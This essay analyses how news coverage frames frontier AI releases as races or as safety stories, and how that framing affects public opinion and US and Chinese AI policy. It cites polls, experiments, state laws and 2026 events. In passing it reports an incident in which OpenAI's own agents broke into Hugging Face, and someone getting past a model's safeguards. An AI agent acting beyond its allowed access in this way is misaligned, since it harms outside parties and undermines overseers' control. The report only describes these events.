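OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of all this. Of the six launch headlines discussed earlier, only Android Central's and The Next Web's mentioned any danger. If the break-in had made reporters treat every OpenAI story as a safety story, more of the headlines should have done so. This fits the idea that reporters lead with safety more often after an incident than at a release, though six headlines are far too few to measure the difference.

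There are good reasons to expect incidents to get more coverage than the risks described in system cards. An incident has a date, a victim and a consequence, and somebody outside the company can often describe it. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an attack before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, so reporters didn't have to rely on OpenAI alone. A system card usually describes what might happen, in the developer's words.

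However, coverage of some releases has led with danger too. Coverage of Mythos did so without any public incident, because Anthropic withheld the model and said why. Language about danger also became more common in AI news after ChatGPT's launch. Mythos, the training pauses and the break-in each involved an event that a reporter can describe in one sentence: a company held something back, stopped work or lost control of its agents.

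The comparison is also biased towards incidents. People remember the break-in because it became a big story, and they wouldn't think of an incident that no newspaper covered. A fair comparison would list all incidents and releases, including minor ones, and count the coverage of each.

Incidents can also change how reporters cover later launches. Bloomberg's article on GPT-6.2 Astra is an example, though its safety material was mostly about earlier problems.

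## Does the frame change what the public thinks?

The frame probably does change what the public thinks, though usually by modest amounts. Experimenters have changed people's answers with news stories about elections, articles about AI's dangers and reminders that other countries are building AI weapons. But there seems to be no published experiment comparing people who read a contest story about a model release with people who read a safety story about the same release. Polls are less helpful than they appear because the wording of the question often introduces its own frame.

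### Lessons from election news

In a typical experiment on strategy coverage, some people read about what a politician's health plan would do, and others read about how the plan could win votes. Both groups then answer the same questions. Alon Zoizner's *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many such studies. It supports the old worry that strategy stories make people more cynical about politics and leave them knowing less about the issues. But Zoizner found no evidence that the stories make people less likely to take part in politics.

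Strategy stories also lower people's opinion of the news item itself, with an effect size (d) of 0.22. This is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read the strategy story would give the lower rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of story made no difference. Strategy coverage may also do some good, since *Strategy News Is Good News* (Zoizner, Shenhav and colleagues, 2020) reports that it reduces affective polarization, the dislike people feel for the other party's supporters.

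The finding about knowledge probably applies best to AI, since time spent reading about benchmark scores leaves less for reading about safeguards. The finding about cynicism is a weaker guide. Strategy stories presumably make people cynical by explaining politicians' actions as attempts to win, but a report that Gemini 3 outscored GPT-5 needn't discuss anyone's motives. The argument over whether Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for publicity is a closer match, and stories like that could make readers cynical about safety warnings in general, including true ones.

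Most voters also have settled views about political parties, while many people know little about AI. That could make opinions about AI easier to change, whichever frame a reporter uses.

### One article, good or bad

In a survey experiment from May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another 877 read a negative article of similar length (roughly 400 words) on the same subjects. A control group of 1,330 saw only a short definition of AI.

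On seven-point scales, the negative article worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, while the positive one improved them by 0.40. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive one didn't measurably lower it. The measure closest to frontier releases was agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The negative article raised it by 0.31 points, and the positive article had no significant effect.

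These effects are fairly large for a single article, but there are reasons to discount them. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read and so wasn't screened this way, which means the people who remained in the article groups may have been more attentive. The two articles also contained different information, so the effects may not come from framing alone. Neither article presented AI as a contest, so the study did not test competition framing.

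Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues used pictures and a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% with the positive message and 55% with the negative one. A headline that someone scrolls past is more like that sentence than like a 400-word article.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

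Some critics say extinction warnings divert attention from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

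One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

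The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a proportionally smaller rise of 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

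This is decent evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't stop a person from worrying about another. But participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, so the experiments can't show whether extinction stories crowd out other stories.

The results also bear on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim that extinction stories distort what the public believes. Reading five headlines moved participants' beliefs a little in the direction she fears. Whether that is a distortion depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

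Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and reached a compatible conclusion. They report that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. As campaigners who want the public to engage with AI policy, they had a practical reason to find out what works, but they aren't neutral. If they are right, a safety story about a new model will affect readers more when it describes what the model could do to their work or their children.

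### Messages about a race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the nearest thing to a test of the geopolitical contest, and published it in 2019, long before ChatGPT. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

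- The nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then responded to two statements. One favoured spending more on military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

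Most of the articles had little effect, but the arms-race article reduced agreement with military spending by 27%. The common-humanity article contained the same warning and had no clear effect, so the difference may have come from Musk, the wording or chance. Zhang and Dafoe ran six tests, one for each combination of three articles and two statements. If none of the articles had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

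The nationalist article may have failed because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had just read its main point, that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore compared different reactions to a race and can't show how people react when they first hear about one.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, which conducts political polls, comes closer to that comparison. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it, and asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. But the poll had no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answers because being asked again made them think the pollster expected a change.

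Similar messages have changed opinions outside AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* describes an experiment in which warnings about China made both Democrats and Republicans more supportive of an assertive foreign policy, regardless of which party the warning came from.

### When other countries build the weapon first

The clearest evidence that rivalry changes opinion concerns weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents to the same survey were asked about developing them if other nations did so first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

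Axios' coverage of the survey added its own frame. The headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), names China, although the article describes the question as being about "another country". Readers who saw only the headline would have thought Americans were reacting to China in particular.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found a similar shift years earlier. He said in a lecture, covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral objections disappeared once they heard that America's adversaries were already developing and deploying autonomous weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent study of 2,500 Americans, found that support also rises when people learn that allies are developing them. An ally's weapon isn't much of a threat, so fear of falling behind can't be the whole explanation. Some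 people may object less to a weapon once having one seems normal.

Information about safety can change opinion on weapons too. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets influenced support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. That isn't quite a test of safety framing against competition framing, because naming an enemy doesn't tell people who is ahead.

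Applying any of this directly to model releases would be risky. People can easily see what they stand to lose if only the enemy has a weapon, but it is much less obvious what an American newspaper reader loses when a Chinese company has the better coding model.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

Three polls measured how important Americans think it is for their country to lead in AI, and their headline figures look very different. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 consider it extremely or very important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, put the figure at 79%, based on the 2025 Gallup survey of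 3,128 adults that also produced the weapons results.

Most of the difference comes from the cutoff each pollster used. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called American leadership "somewhat" important, and adding them brings the total to 77%, almost the same as Gallup's. RAND asked whether Americans see AI as a contest that the country must win and answered with "a resounding yes", but people who rate leadership 6 out of 10 don't necessarily think the country must win. RAND also didn't mention any trade-offs in its question, and most people will say they want their country to lead in something if they don't have to give anything up for it.

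Polls taken during a big news story can repeat its framing in their questions. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,478 adults on 29–31 January 2025, the week that DeepSeek sent Nvidia's shares plunging. In the survey, 60% were concerned about China overtaking America in AI, and 54% wanted the government to invest more "to stay competitive with China". The article gives no earlier figures, so it can't show whether the DeepSeek stories caused the concern. After two questions about China, the survey asked which aspect of AI development worried people most. Only 22% chose national security, about the same as misinformation (24%) and jobs (21%).

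Contest coverage hasn't left the public with a clear idea of who is winning. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought America was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. American models lead the best-known benchmarks, but people may have been thinking of robots and factories, where China has a better claim to lead, or remembering stories about China catching up.

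### Safety or speed

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. TIME published a survey of 1,040 people from June 2024 by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. The institute released another, of 1,007 likely voters, as AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 for Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The options varied a great deal:

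| Source | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| TIME | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution |
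| TIME | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI | Build it fast to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead to China | Put the lead ahead of stricter rules | Majority for rules |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards against extreme risks | No regulation | 78% to 8% |

More people choose the cautious option in every poll, but the margin depends on what the options include. Gallup's cautious option combines AI safety with data security, so someone who has never thought about dangerous models could choose it to protect their bank details. TIME's 75% comes from a question whose cautious option mentions terrorists, which presents safety as a form of national security and makes the fast option sound reckless.

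Responses to the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey varied with how the question was framed. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the same ban. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute presents this as proof that support survives any wording, which is partly fair because even the lowest figure is a majority, but the institute wrote all eight questions.

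Other sponsors have interests too. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. The poll also found strong support for protecting copyright. But sponsorship can't explain the whole pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, reports in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* that 65% of its survey respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

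The most careful study on this question gives a more moderate result. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Before choosing, people read a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks.

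People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. Some pairs must have had the same aim, which pulls both figures towards 50%, so the split was probably nearer 60 to 40 when the aims differed. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than 80 to 9. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

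Because the proposals varied in several ways at once, it was harder for people to pick the answer that sounds responsible. But "innovation" isn't the same as beating China, and the proposals covered workplaces, policing and warfare, not the release of new models.

### What a single reading can't show

In most of these experiments, people read one message and answered questions straight afterwards, so the measured effects may fade within days. Reading about an AI race every week for years, though, might change people's minds in ways that a single article could not.

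Participants also had no choice about what to read and usually saw only one side. Someone following the GPT-6 Astra launch could have seen Android Central's headline about hacking risks and Semafor's summary about surpassing Anthropic within a minute of each other, and their effects might have cancelled out. In Belgian experiments by Kleizen and colleagues on government use of AI, people's existing opinions about government, privacy and AI had more influence than the messages they read.

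Researchers could test the two frames with the Astra launch. Two groups would read articles containing the same facts, but one article would open with Astra's scores against Anthropic's models and the other with its "Critical" cybersecurity rating. A week later, both groups would say what they remembered and what rules they wanted. Any difference between the groups would have to come from the order and emphasis.

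### Why race talk and support for rules coexist

After years of talk about an AI race, most Americans still tell pollsters that they want safety rules even if those rules slow development. These polls don't rule out an effect from the race stories, because support for rules might have been even higher without them. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for limits fell 16 points when respondents thought about China, but it remained ahead.

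Many people also don't see leadership and safety as alternatives. If Gallup put both questions to its whole sample, at least 59% of Americans want both safety rules and the most advanced AI, since 80% want the first and 79% the second. Swartz reports that majorities in a 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and to have stricter rules. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people's views on military spending were almost uncorrelated with their views on cooperating with China (−0.05). A contest story could therefore convince readers that leading matters without reducing their support for rules.

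The public may also have seen fewer stories about an AI race than critics assume. CSET found the competition frame in only a small share of American AI news, although its count ended in 2020.

Personal experience could matter more than either kind of story. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of Americans under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In Pew's survey, young adults were also the least likely to call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, at 26%, compared with 56% of people aged 65 and over. But the AI Policy Institute found that voters under 35 were less worried about AI's risks than older voters, so young people aren't consistently the most cautious.

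Telling a pollster that you would give up the lead has no consequences for you. The weapons surveys suggest that opinion could move quickly if people came to see a rival's AI as a direct threat. Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to be enough to change opinion, because three times as many Americans already believe that as believe the opposite, and majorities still want stricter rules.

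## Does the frame change what governments do?

Officials and companies have often cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI, but have often lost the argument. News coverage of model releases is harder to connect to any government decision. The clearest recent case in which newspaper reporting seems to have influenced AI policy, in November 2026, concerned chip sales rather than a new model.

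### From a headline to a law

News could affect policy in three ways. Officials may notice a problem because reporters cover it. American disaster relief, for example, partly followed television coverage. Officials may also treat the coverage as a sign of what voters want, or they may borrow an argument from it. A governor who already plans to veto a bill can cite a week of headlines about China catching up, in which case the coverage affects only how the governor justifies the veto.

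A release, the lobbying around it and the news about it tend to come at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one influenced officials. In eight days of January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, Scale AI bought its advertisement about winning the "AI War", and Nvidia's shares crashed. If officials talked more about China in February, any of these events could be the reason.

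Lobbyists can also influence how politicians talk about AI without going through the press. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Candidates who want its money have a reason to talk about the AI race, regardless of how newspapers cover it.

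### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argues that race language weakens regulation at home and agreements abroad. Behind it is what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk, so a country should win first and regulate later. At home, race language turns a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival. Abroad, each government avoids binding limits in case they restrain it more than its rival. If both countries reason this way, neither gets a lasting lead and both end up with dangerous systems.

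According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than badly controlled systems take away. His evidence against a lasting lead includes scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity.

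Those scores reflect users' preferences, so a near-tie doesn't show that Chinese models were almost as good at finding security flaws, for example. A small gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because an official who believes America is only a few months ahead may decide it can't spare those months for safety testing.

Abiri sees a milder version of this in China. In 2023 regulators there dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and political controls on content. He acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are opaque and that scholars have to infer motives from public statements and rule changes.

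Much of Abiri's evidence for his political claim consists of quotations, which show that senators and companies used the race argument but not that it changed anyone's decisions. Politicians also use the same language to argue for rules. Abiri himself cites Biden's farewell address, which called for both safeguards and American leadership, and a 2023 speech in which Senator Chuck Schumer launched a framework for AI legislation and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game".

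### Two California bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. If he was worried about losing them to Texas, he was thinking about competition within the US rather than with China.

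Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers now have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law would make it harder to repeat Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

Talk of a race grew louder between SB 1047 and SB 53, with the DeepSeek crash and a federal plan for "global dominance". If that talk had caused the veto of SB 1047, SB 53 should have had a worse chance. The likelier explanation for the different outcomes is that SB 53 leaves out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. The race argument may have helped to weaken the second bill, but ordinary complaints about cost would have done so too.

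### An order Trump had already revoked

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's R1 came out. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies" regardless of whether China would do the same.

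R1 can't have caused the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and the big stories about DeepSeek appeared almost a week after Trump signed the repeal. Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made. The coverage probably made his defence more effective, since few Americans would have recognised DeepSeek's name without the crash and the headlines. It may also have made the repeal harder to criticise, though it would be difficult to measure how much.

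### Who signed in Paris

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also cautioned European governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

America's refusal fits Abiri's argument, but China, the other country supposedly in the race, signed along with about 60 others. The declaration was not binding, so China gave up little by signing. Britain also refused, but its government gave almost the opposite reason from Vance's. It said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

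Agreements were weak before Vance's speech. Abiri points out that the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first such summit in 2023, contained only one firm commitment, to meet again. He blames rivalry for that as well. Rivalry may have contributed, but governments also avoid binding themselves on subjects where they aren't competing.

### Who said "dominance" first?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data-centre construction and discouraging state AI laws. Companies had asked for much of this in March, often in the language of rivalry. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

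The companies' language also appears in government policy, but the dates suggest that the companies took some of it from the government. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, and his order set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Abiri's footnotes show that Google quoted that phrase back to the government with approval. The DeepSeek coverage can't explain the wording either, because the order came three days before Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" post.

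Personal ties to the industry are another possible cause. Michael Kratsios, one of the officials responsible for the plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. People with those backgrounds might well have favoured light regulation even if China had no AI companies.

Alongside deregulation, the plan directed the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Anthropic had asked for something similar in its submission, which also supported maintaining American "dominance". The race argument can therefore help a safety measure win acceptance from officials who dislike regulation.

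China published its own plan for global AI governance a few days later. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu treats the two documents as rival accounts of who should set the rules, one about freedom and innovation, the other about cooperation. She thinks the timing was no coincidence. But China released its plan at an annual conference in Shanghai, so the timing alone is weak evidence that it was responding to Washington.

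### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, had just held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opponents could argue against it without denying that there was a race. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn worried about leaving children and artists unprotected.

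Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December. He wrote that America was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

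Despite the pressure, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law similar to California's, less than two weeks after Trump's order. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026, although the technology industry asked for a veto. In August 2025, Illinois had already banned companies from providing therapy by AI. States may find it easier to regulate specific harms, and one reason may be that it would be hard to argue that AI therapy is essential to beating China.

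Colorado is a better example of retreat. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

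In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat drafted a narrower bill in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two members introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democrat, outlined a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws in force.

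The midterm elections are the simplest explanation for the rewrite. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats had just won both houses, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined the two, so the poll doesn't distinguish voters angry about a nearby data centre from those who feared losing control of a frontier model, and it provides little evidence about the influence of launch coverage.

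Supporters of overriding state laws can make their case without invoking competition with China, because a company with customers in all 50 states would want one set of rules anyway. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December in which the group's head argued mainly that state requirements conflict, citing examples such as laws that require age checks but restrict the data needed for them.

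The speed of AI development can also be an argument against federal control. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, opposed the three-year override in the same debate because, he said, "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Mythos, Hugging Face and a voluntary accord

Officials reacted quickly to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but they had more than news coverage to respond to. Technology companies were already talking privately with the administration, and the National Security Agency had tried the model. The government turned to export controls after someone bypassed the safeguards on a similar model.

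The White House accord of 29 September followed a summer of incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and public calls by AI executives for a slower pace. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

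The accord was a mild response to safety concerns. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord resembles the voluntary partnership that OpenAI requested 18 months earlier, when it was warning about China. In October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, its task is to coordinate the government's work so that America continues to lead the world in the technology.

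By December the accord at least had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Whether the companies meet these deadlines will be better evidence of the accord's value than the fact that they signed it.

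### Talking to the rival

In late September America and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

The rivalry did not prevent an agreement, but it limited what was on offer. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His reasoning closely matches Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice.

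The channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

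Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The narrower second version might allow a drone to choose a target by itself. The idea predates the alarming news of 2026, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

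Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments seem willing to cooperate on accidents and weapons but not to limit how fast they develop AI.

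### Chips

Rivalry with China can also lead to more government control. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China's progress and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Biden imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so excited coverage of chatbots can't have caused the controls, though fear of falling behind clearly contributed.

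Fear of losing to China has been used to justify both restricting chip sales to China and allowing them. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China behind. Nvidia argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology, and in December 2025, after months of lobbying, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

News coverage seems to have mattered more in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear. On 7 November the newspaper reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 buyers with links to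 blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

On 16 November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues say the scandal also fuelled a push in Congress to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Even here, the reporting probably sped up policies that officials already had in mind. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, and lawmakers were revising existing bills. Officials could hardly have written a complicated chip rule from scratch in 18 days. But the government went ahead even though Bessent had a summit with Xi that week, which would have been a good reason to wait.

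### What the news can be credited with

The Nvidia stories gave officials facts that had not been public, about named companies and decisions that somebody in government had to defend. The China angle made the stories more contentious, but the new information probably mattered more than the framing. A report that one model has overtaken another rarely contains such information, and a launch story usually repeats what the company has already published.

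Release coverage helped make DeepSeek a useful example to cite in arguments, but it is hard to credit it with more. The case that race rhetoric from officials and companies influenced policy is stronger, because Trump gave the race as his reason for attacking state laws and holding back on guardrails, and he had the power to act on it. Senators and governors heard the same rhetoric but often went against it in their votes and the bills they signed. The rhetoric was therefore one influence on policy among several, and a weaker one wherever voters, state powers or a specific harm were also involved.

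To better test whether news coverage influences official rhetoric, researchers could review congressional hearings and official speeches from before and after each frontier release. They could record whether speakers who mention the AI race cite a news story, a company or their own agencies. If coverage matters, mentions of the race should rise after heavily covered releases and stay flat after releases of equally capable models that reporters ignored.
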